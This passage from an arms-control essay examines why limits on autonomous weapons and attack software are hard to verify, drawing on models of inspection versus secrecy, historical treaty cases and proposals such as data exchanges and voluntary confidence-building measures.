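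Suppose S is 10, G is 20 and k is 1. For a weapon that takes a long time to build, with a 20% chance of success per period, monitoring needs to detect only 12.5% of attempts. For a faster weapon, with a 50% chance of success, monitoring needs to detect 80%. Suppose also that inspections good enough to detect more than 60% of attempts would reveal too many military secrets. The two states could then agree on a limit for the slow weapon, with a detection rate anywhere between 12.5% and 60%, but no acceptable level of inspection would be enough for the fast one.

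Attack software resembles the fast weapon. The model even somewhat understates the problem with such software, because it assumes that new weapons become known as soon as the attempt succeeds, whereas a state could keep an update secret until it attacked.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would be possible no matter how fast the state could cheat. This is the best argument for research on hashes, protected chips and sealed locks, which could in principle confirm one fact about a drone without exposing the rest of its design.

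Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had no banned weapons left by the later years. It feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to confirm that Germany was still weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would have revealed British weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit only their large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

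Their comparison of two possible nuclear bans is especially relevant to software. To check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, inspectors would need to visit a few large, slow-working plants. A ban on turning existing material into bombs would be much harder to check, because the work is small, quick and easy to disguise, and could happen at any of many military bases. Limits on attack software resemble this second ban, so they would be harder to check than limits on drone airframes, which resemble the first.

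Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe have also studied why some technologies are harder to control than others. Daley (2026) summarises their two scales in *Proving the Negative*. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. The second is how closely the technology is integrated with other activities, since inspectors of a widely used technology will see much that is unrelated to the treaty. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from ordinary industry. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

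A limit on autonomous weapons must also distinguish between two kinds of military armed drone. The table places several weapons on the scales, with this distinction added.

| Item | Military or civilian? | Autonomous or remotely operated? | Integration with other activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | Easy to tell | Not relevant | Low |
| Large uncrewed combat aircraft | Easy to tell | Hard to tell from outside | Moderate to high: shares bases and electronics with crewed aircraft |
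| Small attack drone | Often hard to tell without its warhead | Hard to tell from outside | High: uses commercial parts and serves in many units |
| Attack software | Hard to tell without reading it | Requires access to the code or a trusted lock | High: shares recognition and navigation code with other systems |

Small autonomous drones are the hardest to check because inspectors would need to look closely, and a close look would reveal a lot about the weapon. Large aircraft are easier to check if the treaty counts airframes and ignores software.

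American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar combination of problems with anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much about American military systems. The two sides never agreed on a ban, although they later accepted very intrusive inspections of missiles.

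In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence likewise judged that, for autonomous weapons, "compliance could not be verified", because inspectors would need short-notice access to the weapons' code and states were unlikely to grant it.

The commission was considering a ban on autonomous weapons, but its objection applies equally to a ceiling that counts only drones with certain software. The objection is much weaker against a ceiling on all large uncrewed aircraft, because inspectors would not need the code. Another of its objections, that states had not agreed on a definition, has also been weaker since the Geneva group adopted its working characterisation in September 2026.

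Governments remain just as protective of their code. On the last day of the September session, Türkiye said the group's report should not be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to an automated United Nations transcript. The report covered rules for using these weapons and did not set up inspections, so Türkiye was rejecting in advance a requirement that was not in the text. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, has commercial as well as military reasons to protect its software, and other drone exporters presumably do too.

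### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would give them about a 4% chance of visiting the right one, and seven would give them 10%. Inspectors could improve these odds by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but no calculation could show that 10% was enough and 4% was not. Daley therefore treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. The two sides also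 disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban could also make the technical problem look harder by choosing the assumptions that most favoured a cheater. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the usefulness of this method depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The same could happen with drones. Critics can always assume a better-hidden processor or a faster way to replace a chip, and supporters can always assume that a programmer will report the cheating.

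Daley also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder, though the argument is about training large AI models, not weapons. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare any training run above a certain amount of computation, with monitors collecting records of how each side used its chips. Better tools for analysing these records detect more violations, but they also let a rival work out more about a laboratory's schedule or a country's capacity to mobilise. The monitored side then restricts its data, which increases doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

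In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis reduces both the access that monitors need and the access that the monitored side can safely give. The room for agreement shrinks only if the access that is safe to give falls faster than the access that monitors need. Daley shows that this could happen, but not that it usually will.

Regular reports from protected chips might reveal how often an army updates its drones' software or how many drones are out of service. However, an army that uses small drones in war already loses many secrets about them. Russia and Ukraine have taken apart each other's wrecks for years, so an inspector would learn little new from seeing the same camera and processor. Inspecting large aircraft would reveal more, because they rarely fall into enemy hands.

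To slow the cycle, Daley proposes that experts from both sides test monitoring systems together before governments settle their positions. They would agree in advance on which methods of cheating to try, then measure what the system detects and what sensitive information it reveals. Scientists spent two decades on such work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For autonomous weapons, optimists and pessimists are both guessing at present, so a useful first experiment would be to give engineers a locked weapon-release chip and see how long they took to bypass it.

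Problems other than checking can prevent an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that both sides must first be willing, at least in principle, to make a deal, and that this is doubtful in nuclear arms control today. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, says that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible between adversaries. If so, a negotiator may reject an inspection plan one year and accept it the next, even if the technology has not changed.

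### Bans and rules without inspectors

Governments could also do without inspections. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but doesn't set up a system for checking what armies own. Lasers that measure distances or guide bombs remain legal. Going without inspections works better for lasers than it would for drones, because a group of soldiers with burned retinas would be strong evidence of a violation, while an autonomous drone leaves the same crater as a remotely operated one. Rules on use would therefore benefit from a source of evidence about individual attacks, such as the sealed recorders that Gubrud and Altmann propose.

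Agreements without inspections are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University into four levels of oversight: independent verification, reporting by the states themselves, consultation only, and none. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50, had no oversight.

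The figure is strong evidence that states sometimes sign limits they cannot inspect, but it does not measure how well they kept them. It also counts a short declaration the same as the CFE Treaty and leaves out every negotiation that failed because the parties could not agree on inspections. One of the review's headings misstates the figure as 40% of all regulated weapons, which is a different and unsupported claim.

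Countries can sometimes monitor compliance even when a treaty's text doesn't provide for it. Spies could count the large warships of the 1920s, and a Senate report published by the Federation of American Scientists explains that the Moscow Treaty of 2002 relied on START I's inspections and data exchanges. An unverified limit on attack software would have neither kind of support, because satellites cannot detect software and no other treaty provides for inspecting it.

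The review came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its categories are rough. It describes the top level as verification by an independent body, but its examples include SALT and START, under which the two governments checked each other. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The exact numbers depend on how they classified each treaty, but the decline is hard to dispute.

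They suggest that willing states negotiate outside the CCW, as others did on cluster munitions from 2007. Those states set a deadline and allowed voting, so no single government could block the result, and 111 countries signed. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make using them more embarrassing, but it could not cap the forces of countries that stayed outside, which would probably include the largest producers.

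### Inspections without a ceiling

*New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) proposes a treaty under which the United States and Russia would exchange data on their entire nuclear arsenals, notify each other of changes and inspect warhead storage sites. The treaty would have no central limits, or limits safely above those of New START, so that Washington could respond to China's growing arsenal. It would last five years, with the option of another five. Its main purpose would be to prevent each side from wasting money on threats it had misjudged.

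The proposal is for nuclear weapons, but states could apply the idea to large uncrewed aircraft. Each state could declare how many it had of each type, provide photographs and serial numbers, and admit a few inspectors a year to check the count. It could also notify the others when a type first became able to select its own targets. Since no declaration would oblige a state to scrap anything, governments would have less reason to lie or to fight over definitions. New START's critics and defenders argued for years about 101 converted launchers and bombers largely because those items determined whether the United States was over a limit.

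A treaty without ceilings would still require states to give up some secrecy, because inspectors would see the same hangars whether or not the treaty capped the aircraft inside. A state that wanted to surprise its neighbours would also gain from hiding a new capability, even a legal one. Inspectors could count airframes reliably, but the notice about target selection would be almost impossible to check before the weapon was used. Wreckage or a defector might later show that the notice was false.

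Russia and China might refuse even this exchange. Albertson blames both for much of the collapse of arms control, and says China regards formal agreements as a trick. Smaller groups of neighbours may have more to gain from it, particularly if they fear a surprise attack and don't want to pay for a drone race.

### Voluntary steps

The least demanding option is for governments to share information and make promises without a treaty. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) draws on interviews with officials from every regional group at the United Nations and finds that national positions are more varied than the public debate over a binding treaty suggests. Other possible outcomes include codes of conduct and political statements.

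The Vienna Document, which needed no ratification, shows the strengths and limits of such measures. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, value its flexibility, but note that the lack of legal obligations makes participation less predictable and that the need for consensus has blocked substantial updates. It was last revised in 2011, so it is of limited use for describing drone forces in 2026.

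NSCAI recommended talks with Russia and China about how autonomous weapons might accidentally start or worsen a conflict, and about the need for rigorous testing. Governments could hold these talks without revealing any code. They might also announce exercises that involve large groups of drones, or agree on a hotline for reporting drones that have gone out of control. These steps would reduce the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but they would give very little warning of a deliberate attack.
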